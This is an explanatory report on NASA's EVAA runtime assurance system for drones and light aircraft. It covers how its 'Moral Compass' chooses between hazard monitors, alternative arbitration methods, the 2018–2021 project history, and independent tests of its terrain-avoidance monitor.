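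With two hazards, there is a viability kernel for each one alone, *K*₁ and *K*₂, and a kernel for both together, *K*₁₂. They satisfy

*K*₁₂ ⊆ *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂.

An aircraft in both *K*₁ and *K*₂ can avoid either hazard separately, but it may need different commands for each, so it can still be outside *K*₁₂.

For example, a drone flying 150 feet below an airspace ceiling might have to climb over a ridge. The terrain monitor's recovery maneuver is a climb at 25 feet per second for 8 seconds, which gains 200 feet. The drone would reach the ceiling after 6 seconds and end the maneuver 50 feet above it.

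If levelling off takes two seconds, the drone gains another 25 feet, so the ceiling monitor has to trigger when the drone has climbed 125 feet, five seconds into the recovery. If the ceiling monitor gets control, the drone stops 50 feet short of the height that the terrain recovery needs. With illustrative weights of 30 for a crash and 1 for a breach, the Moral Compass lets the terrain monitor finish the climb. This is sensible, but the drone still breaches the ceiling, which the ceiling monitor would have prevented if it had been working alone.

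There may have been a better escape a few seconds earlier. Suppose the drone is flying up a valley that narrows until there is no room to turn. iGCAS lets the drone continue as long as at least one escape clears the terrain, so it does not trigger at the mouth of the valley, because climbing would clear it. Once the valley is too narrow to turn in, climbing is the only escape left, and the ceiling blocks it. A monitor that accounted for the ceiling would have turned the drone around at the mouth of the valley.

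Manoeuvre exclusion solves this only if the ceiling monitor rules out the climb before the terrain monitor calculates that it can wait. If the software applies the exclusions only after a monitor has requested control, it may be too late to turn.

Under ASTM's standard, a designer also has to treat EVAA's monitors as parts of one system and examine how they behave together, rather than prove each one safe separately and assume that the combination is safe. The 2021 text of *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* applies to several runtime assurance systems on one aircraft only if they do not compete to output the same data, and EVAA's monitors all compete for the autopilot.

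### Switching, ties and unreliable numbers

The Moral Compass may switch repeatedly between monitors if their estimates of the consequences change as the aircraft moves. Suppose the traffic monitor estimates a consequence of 50 and commands a left turn, while the terrain monitor estimates 48. The left turn brings the aircraft closer to the terrain, so the terrain estimate rises to 52 and the aircraft begins to roll right, which raises the traffic estimate. If the aircraft takes a second to roll into a turn and the software compares the estimates ten times a second, the aircraft may complete neither turn and fly straight on towards both hazards.

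Earlier NASA and Air Force systems addressed similar problems. iGCAS keeps to the direction it has chosen, and Auto ACAS changes its choice only at intervals. Skoog's 2018 diagram lists "monitor persistence checks" among EVAA's integrity functions. Judging by their name, these checks detect a monitor that requests control for too long or too often, but the diagram does not show how EVAA responds.

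A designer could also require a new monitor's consequence to exceed the current monitor's by some margin before the new one takes over. With a 20 percent margin, the terrain monitor in the example would need to report more than 60. The margin would occasionally keep the wrong monitor in control, but only when the two accidents were about equally bad.

EVAA also needs a rule for exact ties, but neither Skoog's interview with Aviation Week nor NASA's diagrams describe it. Skoog said in the interview that people should be able to know EVAA's outcome in a given situation. If the software broke ties by whichever message arrived first, two identical flights could end differently. It could avoid this by leaving the current monitor in control, and by using a fixed ranking when no monitor has control yet.

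Comparing consequences also requires a common scale. If one developer's monitor scores accidents from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 100, the second will win most conflicts regardless of the danger. EVAA's documented solution is to have every monitor follow the same rules of behaviour. By May 2021 the team was also using the same avoidance code for aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace. This makes the estimates more consistent but the monitors less independent, because one programming error could affect all of them. Even with a common scale, someone has to decide how much noise reduction over a school would justify a slightly higher risk of losing the drone.

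Even on a common scale, choosing the maximum favours monitors that overestimate. Suppose the true consequences of two accidents are 50 and 40, and each monitor's estimate can be wrong by up to 20 in either direction, with all errors equally likely and independent. The Moral Compass would prioritise preventing the less serious accident about 28 percent of the time. If the true consequences are 1,000 and 30, errors of that size never change the choice. The rule is therefore more reliable when the losses differ greatly, such as a life and a machine, than when they are similar.

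Estimates of probability are harder to check than estimates of severity, because nobody can observe the accident that a recovery prevented. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that engineers at Langley, another NASA centre, built around the same kind of estimate. The system assesses risk while a drone is flying in a city, and then either the software or the pilot carries out a contingency plan. A pilot can question a doubtful estimate when there is time, but in the last few seconds before a collision EVAA has to act on the estimates it has.

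Skoog's remedy for wrong weights was testing. The team would put the aircraft through many hazardous situations, in simulation and in flight, until they had enough data to show that it followed the rules. Skoog compared this to parents handing over the car keys once a child has proved trustworthy. Reviewers can detect a misapplied weight by checking whether the aircraft followed the rules, but to detect a badly chosen weight, they also need to see which accidents the aircraft accepted and judge whether those outcomes were acceptable.

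### Fixed priorities

A fixed ranking of monitors needs no weights, but it can't reflect how a monitor's importance changes with the situation. For example, terrain avoidance protects lives in a Cirrus but only property in the drone near the tower.

Ranking outcomes works better. A designer could make NASA's order a strict rule, so that any threat to life outranks any threat to property, and any threat to property outranks the mission. This rule gives the right answer for the tower without anyone having to decide whether a life is worth 1,000 or 10,000. It also resists small errors, because no estimate of property damage can outweigh a life.

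Applied strictly, though, the rule would keep the drone from ever flying, because every flight carries some small risk to people on the ground and the rule always puts that risk above the mission. The designer would have to set a probability below which a threat to life no longer counts, and that threshold would work much like a weight.

EVAA keeps one fixed priority from NASA's original 2011 project, which is that a safety monitor can overrule the untrusted controller. The project's plan also included choosing landing or crash sites from maps of population density and buildings, an early way to estimate the consequences for people on the ground.

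Collins Aerospace's design selects the monitor with the highest confidence. Engineers generate the selector from formal specifications and prove that it meets them. Confidence is useful when several monitors assess the same danger with different sensors. When the dangers differ, it can lead to the wrong choice, because a monitor reporting a minor boundary violation with 99 percent confidence would be selected over one reporting a fatal collision with 60 percent confidence. A proof of correctness would also be valuable for EVAA, since "select the largest number" is easy to specify. It would guarantee that the Moral Compass follows the rule, but not that the numbers are right.

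### Solving for every hazard at once

Control engineers have another approach, which puts all the hazards into one calculation. A control barrier function is a quantity *h* that is positive while the aircraft is inside a limit and zero at the limit. The controller has to satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the aircraft gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. Each hazard produces one such condition on the controls, and a computer looks for the command closest to the one the autopilot requested that satisfies them all.

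Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call the conditions compatible if at least one command satisfies all of them. The drone below the ceiling makes a simple example. If *z* is the height it has gained in feet and *u* is its climb rate, the ceiling requires

*u* ≤ α(150 − *z*).

If the terrain requires a climb of at least 25 feet a second until the drone has gained 200 feet, both conditions can hold only while α(150 − *z*) is at least 25. With α set to 0.2 per second, this is true until the drone has climbed 25 feet, which takes one second. The calculation therefore detects the conflict four seconds before the separate ceiling monitor would trigger. If the software also checks the whole predicted climb, it can detect the conflict before the drone enters the valley.

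Cohen and colleagues prove that the conditions are always compatible when they set upper and lower limits on quantities that the controls can steer independently. For example, when a drone is at height *y*, a floor at height *f* requires a climb rate of at least −α(*y* − *f*), and a ceiling at height *g* allows at most α(*g* − *y*). The maximum exceeds the minimum by α(*g* − *f*), which is positive whenever the ceiling is above the floor, so there is always a climb rate that satisfies both limits. They demonstrate the method on a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane.

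The proof's main condition does not hold in the valley. To cross the ridge with enough clearance, the drone needs to be 200 feet higher, which puts the floor 50 feet above the ceiling. The proof also does not account for limits on the controls, and a drone may not be able to climb at the rate the calculation requires.

*SafeSpace* (2026) addresses conditions that are too strict to satisfy together. It builds on a method that lets the computer adjust α during the calculation, and adds variables that loosen several conditions at once. In the ceiling example, raising α to 0.5 would keep the conditions compatible until the drone had climbed 100 feet. The drone could use more of the available space, but the ceiling would still be 50 feet too low. The guarantee in *SafeSpace* likewise depends on the conditions being compatible in a sense the paper defines.

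Another extension, *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025), covers "and" and "or" combinations of constraints, as well as rules that require only a certain number of constraints in a group to hold. A rule of that last kind could let an aircraft give up one limit out of three, but it would not be enough for the drone near the tower, where it matters which limit is given up.

Joint optimisation can find escapes that are not on EVAA's list, such as a gentle climbing turn halfway between two standard manoeuvres. But engineers have to build and verify one model that contains every hazard, which is close to the single "mother of all" monitor that Skoog's team wanted to avoid. Adding a hazard to that model can make previously compatible conditions incompatible.

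The method needs another rule for when no command is safe. Designers commonly let the computer break a condition but assign larger penalties to more serious violations. Those penalties serve the same purpose as EVAA's weights, so designers must still decide which accident is worse. Optimisation may be more useful during design, when engineers could search for places like the valley and then move the trigger thresholds or add a monitor that covers both hazards. The aircraft could still use EVAA's simpler switch in flight.

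### Who sets the weights

Skoog told Aviation Week that the architecture "does not dictate what that weighting should be". A regulator, or whoever has authority where the aircraft operates, would supply the rules of behaviour. Graham Warwick gave the example of a drone that flies across open country in Oklahoma and loads local rules on privacy and noise when it enters Tulsa's airspace. Some people had worried that NASA's test flights would disturb wild animals, and according to Warwick, Skoog wanted the rules to account for this.

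Separating the software from the weights makes sense because engineers can check once that the Moral Compass selects the highest number, and an elected council is a better judge of acceptable noise than a programmer at Edwards. The separation also makes the aircraft's priorities visible to anyone with access to the rules.

The choice of authority matters because the owner of a drone and the people near it have different interests. In the example of the drone and the tower, suppose EVAA multiplies each weight by the probability of the accident. With weights of 1,000 for the piloted aircraft and 30 for the tower and drone, EVAA sacrifices the drone once the chance of a mid-air collision exceeds 3 percent. If the owner raises the second weight to 300, EVAA doesn't sacrifice the drone until that chance exceeds 30 percent, which shifts most of the danger to the other pilot.

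One company, MTSI, has already built software from EVAA that leaves some of these choices to the user. Its *Supervised Autonomous Function Executive* describes a product that keeps a vehicle from violating "user selected criteria". A military user may have good reasons to choose its own limits, but on a civil aircraft a regulator would need to set at least the weights that affect other people.

One reader who commented on Skoog's interview asked about a moral compass defined by Nazis or al-Qaeda. The framework has no defence against malicious weights because it is designed to apply whatever weights it receives. The only protection would be to control who can load a set of rules, as with any other safety-critical data on an aircraft.

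Skoog's reply also leaves out a judgement built into the framework, which is that the Moral Compass takes the largest consequence instead of adding consequences together. Suppose a left turn would prevent one accident with a consequence of 100, while a right turn would prevent two others with consequences of 60 each. EVAA turns left and accepts two accidents with a total consequence of 120. This choice is reasonable if the first accident would kill someone and the others would only damage property, but hard to defend if all three would injure people. A regulator can't correct this in every case by changing the weights, because the right choice depends on which accidents occur together.

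Weights also cannot protect anything that the monitors do not measure. If no monitor estimates noise, a city's noise rule has no effect on the switch. Inverardi, Mirandola and colleagues propose a more systematic process, SLEEC@run.time, which turns social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements into formal rules that software evaluates and enforces while a system runs. A similar process for EVAA could check that some monitor covers each of a city's requirements.

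Rules that vary by place add a timing problem. If a drone crosses into Tulsa's airspace halfway through an escape maneuver, new weights could give control to a different monitor and reverse the turn. The simplest fix would be to keep the old weights until the maneuver is complete.

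## The second EVAA design and its simulator tests, 2018 to 2021

The first-phase drone had three safety monitors and flew over test ranges with a safety pilot standing by. Skoog's team wanted the second version of EVAA to cross open country without a radio link, so the design needed more monitors and a way to handle onboard failures that nobody on the ground could fix.

NASA, the FAA and the Defense Department shared the new project, Resilient Autonomy. The Defense Department supported it as a Joint Capability Technology Demonstration, which tries out new technology for several armed services at once. NASA's *Autonomous Systems* dates the defence funding to 2019 and lists Amazon Prime Air, U.S. Southern Command and U.S. Special Operations Command among the partners. GovConWire's *MTSI to Help NASA Establish Framework for FAA Certification of Autonomous Aircraft* (2018) reported that the contractor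 MTSI had joined in October 2018 to write part of the code. According to SpaceRef's *NASA and MTSI to Partner towards Developing a Certifiable Autonomous Aircraft Framework*, the agreement was to last 24 months, and MTSI would pay for its share from its own innovation budget.

The team chose L3Harris's HQ-90, which takes off on rotors and then flies on wings. It weighs about 13 times as much as the first-phase drone and can fly for 12 hours or more. In summer 2021, NASA planned to send one from Armstrong over rural areas to Camp Roberts, a National Guard post in central California, while avoiding terrain, obstacles and other aircraft. NASA also planned flights between Edwards and China Lake to test whether EVAA could respond to an emergency by continuing safely or by abandoning the mission and returning to base.

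### From the sensors to the autopilot

The HQ-90 was to detect other aircraft by receiving ADS-B, the radio signal with which many aircraft broadcast their position, and by using a small radar to find those that broadcast nothing. It would determine its own position by satellite and inertial navigation, with cameras as a temporary backup. Skoog's layout labels the drone's links to the ground as "non-safety critical", apart from those fitted only for flight tests. The drone therefore had to stay safe if those non-critical links failed.

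An input coupler connects the aircraft's equipment to EVAA, presumably to convert each sensor's signals into a common format. The data then go to the integrity manager, which replaces the input manager in ASTM's diagram. Hook and Skoog distinguish integrity from redundancy. Two identical satellite receivers are redundant, but the same jamming can make both wrong while their readings still agree. An integrity check compares different kinds of data. For example, a drone flying at 50 knots with 30 degrees of bank should turn by about 12.6 degrees a second. If its compass heading stays constant, at least one reading is wrong, but more data are needed to find out which.

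The monitors use the checked data, along with maps and predicted paths from shared helper functions. Each monitor that needs control sends a request to the Moral Compass, and the output coupler translates the winning request for the autopilot. In 2018 Skoog listed couplers for the small first-phase drone, the HQ series, a Cozy light aeroplane and a towed glider.

ASTM's diagram has one trusted recovery controller. NASA split that job between the coupler and whatever autopilot the aircraft already had. This makes EVAA much easier to move to another aircraft, but it also makes the autopilot part of the fallback. In the earlier work on light aircraft, the monitor treated the autopilot as untrusted. In EVAA, an autopilot that does not respond to a command to turn right defeats every monitor at once. A manufacturer would have to certify at least the autopilot functions that the recoveries use,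 or provide another way to fly them.

Hobbs and colleagues cite EVAA as an example of a network that keeps each hazard's monitor and recovery separate, in contrast to a single traffic-avoidance function that also accounts for the ground. They use "multi-monitor" differently from NASA, for designs that add checks such as a failure monitor or a human supervisor to the safety monitor. The second EVAA design fits both senses because it has several hazard monitors and a set of functions that check the system itself.

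### Separation, boundaries and emergencies

Skoog's 2018 diagram lists eight hazard monitors. The later diagram by Hook and Skoog has five, for air collision, ground collision, airspace boundaries, obstacle spacing and staying "well clear" of other aircraft. It omits the monitors for weather, people on the ground, and privacy and personal space. The later design covers fewer hazards but is easier to test, because five monitors make ten possible pairs instead of 28.

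Two of the five monitors deal with other aircraft: the well-clear monitor keeps a comfortable distance, and the air-collision monitor acts at the last moment. Suppose a 50-knot drone and a 120-knot aeroplane are flying head-on, closing at 287 feet a second. A well-clear monitor that acts at 4,000 feet has almost 14 seconds and can use a gentle turn. If a ridge blocks that turn, the terrain monitor should easily take priority, because coming too close to another aircraft does no damage in itself. As the gap narrows, the collision monitor reports a far higher consequence. Using two monitors lets the aircraft's priorities change with the danger, and the Moral Compass does not count the same aeroplane twice because it takes only the largest number.

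The geofence has a counterpart called geo-recovery, which Skoog lists with the forced landing system among EVAA's "contingency managers". The name suggests that it brings the aircraft back after the aircraft crosses a boundary. The 2018 diagram also has contingency managers for returning to base and for deciding where to land.

Other functions, including self-health checks, test whether EVAA itself is working. The outer loop integrity verifier, which began as a monitor for cheap autopilots, now includes boundary cross-checks and mission-progress checks. NASA's diagrams give only the names of these checks, but a progress check would be useful if, for example, a faulty route planner kept flying a drone toward a no-fly zone and the geofence monitor correctly turned it back each time. The drone would stay within its limits but never reach its destination, and an HQ-90 could continue like this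 for 12 hours. A progress check could detect the problem and have the in-flight re-planner, another new component, find a different route.

### Why EVAA has a second switch

A forced landing is difficult to handle with a single switch. The landing system needs control for minutes, or the aircraft will come down somewhere worse. The collision monitors need control for seconds, and the descent itself may trigger the terrain monitor.

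Hook and Skoog give three reasons for adding a second switch. It addresses what to do when integrity degrades, it lets the safety monitors keep working in an emergency, and it reflects "certitude differences with emergency systems". Their slides include a diagram of two switch controllers but no explanation of how commands pass from one to the other.

Most likely, one switch selects where the aircraft should go, and the other decides whether a safety monitor must interrupt. After an engine failure, the first would replace the mission software with the forced landing system. The second would still let the traffic monitor turn the aircraft away from a collision, just as it would on a normal flight.

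This reading would also explain the remark about certitude. A terrain monitor compares a predicted path with measured ground heights, and engineers can check both closely. A forced landing system must estimate from a map whether people are likely to be in a field when the aircraft lands. It would be unwise to let the less certain system suppress the more certain one for the whole descent.

Failing sensors are a different problem, because a monitor with bad data may be worse than no monitor. The HQ-90's camera-based navigation was meant for "transient operation" without satellite signals. Suppose its position error grows by one foot for every 100 feet flown. At 50 knots, the error after two minutes is about 100 feet, as large as the terrain buffer in NASA's earlier drone tests. As the error grows, the terrain monitor has to intervene more often, and at some point, which NASA's slides do not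 specify, the aircraft ought to land.

### An engine failure with traffic ahead

Suppose the engine of a winged drone stops, and the drone glides at 50 knots, moving ten feet forward for each foot it descends. The forced landing system picks an empty field 9,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet below. Gliding there uses 900 feet of altitude, which leaves 300 feet to spare.

A piloted aeroplane then approaches head-on. The traffic monitor sends a request for a right turn at 40 degrees of bank. The drone turns through 90 degrees, holds that course for five seconds and then turns back towards the field. The detour adds about 780 feet to its path, and the drone loses 78 feet of height over that distance. If the steep turns increase its rate of descent by half, it loses about another 40 feet. The drone still reaches the field with about 180 feet to spare.

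If it had begun with only 100 feet to spare, it would come down about 200 feet short. The forced landing system would need to find another site as soon as it regained control, and if the nearest one was a road, the traffic monitor's turn would have moved some of the danger to drivers. A good estimate of consequence would include that before the turn. NASA's documents cover only part of this sequence:

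| Step | What NASA documents | Undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| EVAA detects the failure | Self-health checks, and status reports from the flight controls | Which readings count as an engine failure |
| The forced landing system takes over | A forced landing system and a second switch | How the second switch makes the change |
| The traffic monitor requests a turn | Safety monitors still work in an emergency | Whether the monitor stops considering climbs |
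| The traffic monitor gets control | The highest consequence wins, and people come before property | Whether a lost landing site raises the consequence of turning |
| The drone resumes its landing | A monitor gives up control once the danger has passed | Whether the system chooses a site again from the new height |

The question about climbs matters most. A collision monitor predicts its escapes using constants that describe the aircraft with its engine running. If it still relied on a climbing turn without engine power, it would act too late and then command a climb the drone could not sustain. The monitors therefore need a second set of constants for gliding flight and a signal to switch to it.

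### Four builds and a home simulator

In 2020, NASA described the team's plan to add EVAA's functions in four builds. In the first, EVAA only read the sensors. In the second, it could command the autopilot, but only when a person threw a switch to start a chosen avoidance manoeuvre. NASA called this the pilot-activated recovery system. The third build added the air and ground collision monitors, so it was the first in which two monitors could conflict. The fourth was to add forced landing, well clear, airspace boundaries, re-planning and the health checks.

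Nelson Brown, the project's chief engineer, said the pilot-activated phase was meant to show how the aircraft and autopilot actually respond. Engineers would build models from these measurements, and the collision monitors would use the models to predict how much room each escape needs and when to begin it.

The team was preparing to fly this phase when California ordered people to stay at home in spring 2020. The aircraft may have been a Lancair light aeroplane from Langley. The project had begun flying the terrain monitor on it in 2019, and NASA had planned to continue those flights into 2020 and add air-collision avoidance. The aircraft was probably not an HQ-90, since the first of those did not reach Armstrong until September 2020.

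Instead, the engineers worked from home and connected the real EVAA hardware to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. X-Plane produced the signals that an aircraft's sensors would normally send, and EVAA sent its commands to an autopilot inside the simulator. Ethan Williams, the software lead, flew a demonstration from home with a joystick while the FAA and Defense Department watched by video call. EVAA interrupted when it detected a danger. One person had to fly the aircraft and do the supporting jobs that several people normally share in a flight test.

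The real hardware could expose faults in timing and communication that a simulated computer would hide. But when EVAA began flying the pilot-activated manoeuvres in the simulator in early May, the team was measuring a simulated aircraft. A real one might respond more slowly, and a simulator test that uses the same model for the prediction and the aircraft can't reveal that difference. The project's engineers knew of the problem, and NASA wrote that they recognised the limits of simulated data in their work with the FAA on certification.

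### The air-collision and forced-landing results

NASA published two performance claims at the end of the project. The first is that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones. NASA does not name those standards or give the number of encounters or the collision rate. The abstract of *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* reports that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards, but it also gives no figures.

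Engineers usually measure this kind of performance with a risk ratio, the probability of a collision when the system is used divided by the probability when it isn't. If 500 of 10,000 simulated encounters end in a collision without the system and 25 do with it, the risk ratio is 0.05. The result depends heavily on the choice of encounters, because slow, distant crossings are easier to handle than aircraft that turn at the last moment. A fair comparison with a standard would need the mix of encounters that the standard assumes.

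It would also need realistic sensors. NASA does not report whether the simulated radar ever missed an aircraft. If EVAA achieves a risk ratio of 0.05 against aircraft it detects, but the radar detects only four in five aircraft in time, the overall ratio rises to 0.24. The radar might therefore matter far more than the avoidance software against aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The simulator result is encouraging for the software, but without these details nobody can tell how closely an HQ-90 in flight would match it.

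NASA also claims that, over countryside and wilderness, the forced landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot relying on "line of sight". The team evaluated the system in several ways, and NASA adds that "many" were "inspected in the field", which probably means that people visited the landing sites the system had chosen. If so, this is better evidence than simulator tests alone, because an inspector can find a ditch or fence that is missing from the map.

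The comparison with a pilot's line of sight is plausible too. A pilot low in a valley cannot see a meadow behind the next ridge, but a computer with a map can find it. The pilot has the advantage when something has changed since the map was made, such as when a tractor is now in a flat field. NASA gives no count of the sites or of the pilots' choices. The claim does not extend to towns, where an empty place to land is much harder to find.

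### The HQ-90 and the Alta 8

The first HQ-90, named Lewis, arrived at Armstrong in crates on 30 September 2020, and two engineers assembled it the next day. NASA (2020) expected a second, named Clark, by the end of that year, with acoustic sensors in its wings to detect other aircraft. NASA planned to keep one and give the other to the Defense Department.

Norris and Warwick's *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* described final simulator tests, with flights on the two drones still to come. In May 2021, Norris told Aviation Week's listeners to expect the flights "maybe later this year". In its closing account, NASA attributed the failure to complete flight tests to the pandemic. That wording does not rule out some flights, but NASA's accounts of the project mention no EVAA flights on an HQ-90 or during the planned trip to Camp Roberts.

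In March 2021, the team flew another drone, an Alta 8, over Rosamond North Lakebed at Armstrong to collect data with a navigation module that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had built. Better navigation would help every monitor that relies on a map, especially when satellite signals fail. But these flights did not test how EVAA chooses between monitors.

MTSI, whose staff worked inside NASA's team, later wrote that EVAA "has flown on several aircraft since 2010". Hook and Skoog date EVAA's first phase to between 2015 and 2017, so MTSI was probably also counting earlier flights of the terrain monitor. Those flights are evidence for one part of EVAA, but the published evidence for the second design as a whole, with its larger set of monitors and its second switch, comes from simulators.

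### The operator's display and the transfer of the software

EVAA's Intent Manager tells people what the aircraft is about to do. In the design, it connects to the pilot's display, the ground station and the radio, and to the lights and loudspeakers that warn people nearby. This was worth working on because pilots in the earlier drone tests had sometimes been unsure who was flying.

A team from California State University, Northridge, worked with Armstrong on the improved interface that JPL presented in 2022. One display shows which manoeuvres would clear the ground, and another shows which would avoid other aircraft. A third helps the operator assess approaching traffic, and a fourth shows the simulated flight live. The researchers planned to test the displays with people in simulated flights, measuring their workload and how easy they found the screens to use, but the poster reports no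 results.

When monitors conflict, separate ground and air displays may show the same left turn as safe on one and blocked on the other, and the operator has to combine them in a few seconds. To help the operator trust the aircraft, the most useful addition would be a plain statement of which monitor has control and which one it overruled.

Before the HQ-90 flight tests, NASA shared a version of the software with several other agencies for possible use on military and civil aircraft, according to Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Ends, Autonomy Research Ongoing*, which marks the end of the project, includes a simulator image of the terrain monitor taking control of a small drone from its pilot. Armstrong's technology transfer office then managed the code. Alaska's bush pilots were looking into it, as were NASA researchers working on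 air taxis and cargo drones.

A company that receives the code is still far from flying it. Skoog told Aviation Week in 2021 that aviation companies develop software in isolation and asked "who wants to take ownership of somebody else's code?" Some fairly large companies were still evaluating EVAA at the time, but Skoog did not name them.

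## Independent tests of the terrain monitor for light aircraft, 2022 to 2025

NASA's closing account of Resilient Autonomy gave no failure rate for any of EVAA's monitors. The FAA then sponsored two outside teams to evaluate the terrain monitor on light aeroplanes. A University of Tulsa team ran it on a simulated Cessna 172 and on recordings of real flights. Blackbird Aerospace, a Californian company, flew it on a real aeroplane. Both teams tested the monitor by itself, so neither tested the Moral Compass or a conflict between monitors.

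The FAA's interest came from the accident record. In 2019, 414 people died in US general aviation accidents. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that terrain avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 percent of fatal accidents in general aviation, saving about 110 lives a year.

The Tulsa team was not entirely independent of NASA. Loyd Hook had written papers on EVAA with Skoog, who, along with Ethan Williams, advised the team on tuning. The team still found that the monitor often intervened for no reason, although it rarely let the aeroplane crash.

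### An autopilot for the escape

The Tulsa team wrote an autopilot to fly the monitor's escapes in a Cessna 172 modelled in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. The autopilot applies full power, pulls up and converts any surplus speed into height. It then climbs steadily at 75 knots, the speed at which this Cessna gains height fastest.

Below 75 knots, the Tulsa autopilot holds the aeroplane level until it regains speed. An ordinary speed controller would lower the nose to regain speed, which would be dangerous here. The autopilot also limits the wing's angle to the airflow to prevent a stall, and is designed to keep the load below 3.42 g, 10 percent under the Cessna's structural limit. In tests that began in a 20-degree dive at 50 to 90 knots, the aeroplane recovered in less than four seconds and lost at most about 80 feet of altitude.

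Speed matters so much because it is stored height. If an aeroplane slows from *v*₁ to *v*₂ without losing energy to drag, it can gain

*h* = (*v*₁² − *v*₂²) / 2*g*.

A Cessna that enters the escape at 120 knots can gain about 390 feet by slowing to 75 knots, its best climbing speed. If it enters at 55 knots, the formula gives −115 feet, which means the engine has to supply the energy of a 115-foot climb to bring the aeroplane up to 75 knots. The aeroplane flies level while it accelerates, possibly towards rising ground.

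### How accurately EVAA predicted the escape

EVAA checks the terrain only in a corridor around each predicted path, so the Tulsa team measured how far the aeroplane strayed outside it. The team flew each escape in JSBSim and calculated

excess deviation = distance from the predicted path − half-width of the corridor.

A positive result means that the aeroplane left the corridor. The team ran 645 trials, usually changing one condition at a time.

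Straight climbs stayed inside the corridor at all 14 speeds tested, from 55 to 120 knots. Right turns went outside it at five of those speeds and left turns at ten, by as much as 200 feet. Turns also went outside the corridor in winds above 10 knots. If the aeroplane was banked more than 35 degrees when the escape began, the error could reach 600 feet.

Weight also caused errors. EVAA's prediction uses the aeroplane's total weight but not where the load sits. In eight tests with normal loads, straight climbs and right turns stayed inside the corridor, but half of the left turns did not. Heavier loads caused most of the errors.

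Hook and colleagues call the predictions exceptional overall. That is fair for straight climbs and moderate bank angles, but not for left turns that leave the corridor at ten of 14 speeds. Not all the errors were dangerous. In earlier tests, the Cessna turned more tightly and climbed better than EVAA predicted, which would usually take it further from a ridge ahead, but a tighter turn could still bring it over an unchecked hill on the inside.

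### The 98.45 percent protection rate

The team then tested the whole system with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many randomly chosen cases. The simulation placed the Cessna at random over 2,500 square miles of southern California, half of it fairly flat and half mountainous. It also varied the wind and the aeroplane's speed, bank, heading, and rate of climb or descent. The team discarded any starting position in which the monitor immediately triggered an escape, because the aeroplane was already in danger.

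In each run, one autopilot held the aeroplane on its initial course, which often descended towards the ground. EVAA checked for danger once a second. When it triggered, the recovery autopilot took over, and the team compared the resulting flight path with detailed US Geological Survey terrain heights.

The monitor activated in 49,804 of the 64,493 runs, and the aeroplane still hit the ground in 771 of the runs with an activation. The protection rate was therefore 98.45 percent, rounded to 98.5 in the report's abstract. In one further run the aeroplane crashed without an activation, but the team excluded that run because the aeroplane had started very close to the terrain.

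| Escape | Activations | Protection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left climbing turn | 7,337 | 96.61% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.65% |
| Right climbing turn | 41,869 | 98.78% |

Left turns failed almost three times as often as right turns. Hook and colleagues attribute this to the tuning of the predictions, which is consistent with the earlier trials. But part of the difference may arise because EVAA used left turns in harder terrain. Random terrain should call for left and right turns about equally often, yet EVAA chose right turns in 84 percent of cases. Over flat ground all three escapes look equally good, and if the software breaks such ties by turning right, most of the easy cases would count as right turns.

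Most of the crashes happened in the mountains, and many began close to the stall speed. Wind and bank angle had almost no effect on how close the aeroplane came to the ground. The compressed terrain map also caused little trouble. This version raises each tile above all the heights it replaces, so the map was typically about 15 feet too high, which errs on the safe side.

The protection rate counts every activation without a crash as a success, so unnecessary activations can raise it. The team did not repeat the runs with the monitor switched off, and some of the aeroplanes that avoided a crash might have missed the ground anyway. If half of the activations were unnecessary and all 771 crashes came from the other half, the protection rate against real threats would be 96.9 percent.

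The simulation also left out some of the conditions that had caused trouble before. Every run used a lightly loaded Cessna weighing 1,754 pounds, with one pilot and the same amount of fuel. The earlier trials with normal loads had included weights up to 2,264 pounds. A heavier aeroplane climbs more slowly, and EVAA predicts its left turns less accurately, so the protection rate could well be lower with passengers on board.

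### Four months of flights over Los Angeles

To find out how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary flying, which simulated dives cannot show, the Tulsa team replayed ADS-B recordings of Cessna 172 flights around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County between January and April 2021. The team split each recording wherever more than 30 seconds of data were missing, which left 8,241 flight segments and about 3,377 flight hours.

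EVAA would have activated in 2,806 of those segments, or 34 percent. Some segments may belong to the same flight, so the number of interrupted flights could be slightly lower. In total, EVAA would have activated 6,757 times, about twice per flight hour.

None of these flights ended in a collision with the ground. Hook and colleagues judged a few of the activations justified, such as those that occurred while a pilot practiced an emergency landing, but real threats are extremely rare. The FAA's baseline for general aviation is 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. If terrain avoidance prevented 26.2 percent of these accidents, it would prevent one in about 390,000 flight hours. At two activations an hour, pilots would experience roughly 780,000 activations for each fatal accident prevented.

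That estimate is rough, because Van Nuys has a lot of training traffic and may not be typical. But even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, pilots would have ample reason to switch the system off.

About 350 segments, 4 percent of the total, had five or more activations each and together accounted for about 2,900, or 43 percent of all activations. These segments were mostly training flights that circled the same airport and triggered the monitor at the same point on each circuit.

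### Runways, practice landings and bad data

To allow for normal landings, EVAA stores a rectangle around each known runway and suppresses activations inside it. The team tested this on 2,318 segments from March 2021. Suppression reduced the number of activations from 3,482 to 1,819 and the share of segments affected from 60 percent to 34 percent.

Most of the remaining activations happened just outside the rectangles. A common case was the touch-and-go, in which a student pilot lands and takes off again without stopping. The aeroplane triggered the monitor while low and still lining up with the runway. If EVAA had been in control, it would have applied full power and perhaps begun a steep turn a few feet above the ground, close to other aircraft. Hook and colleagues warn that this could endanger the aeroplane.

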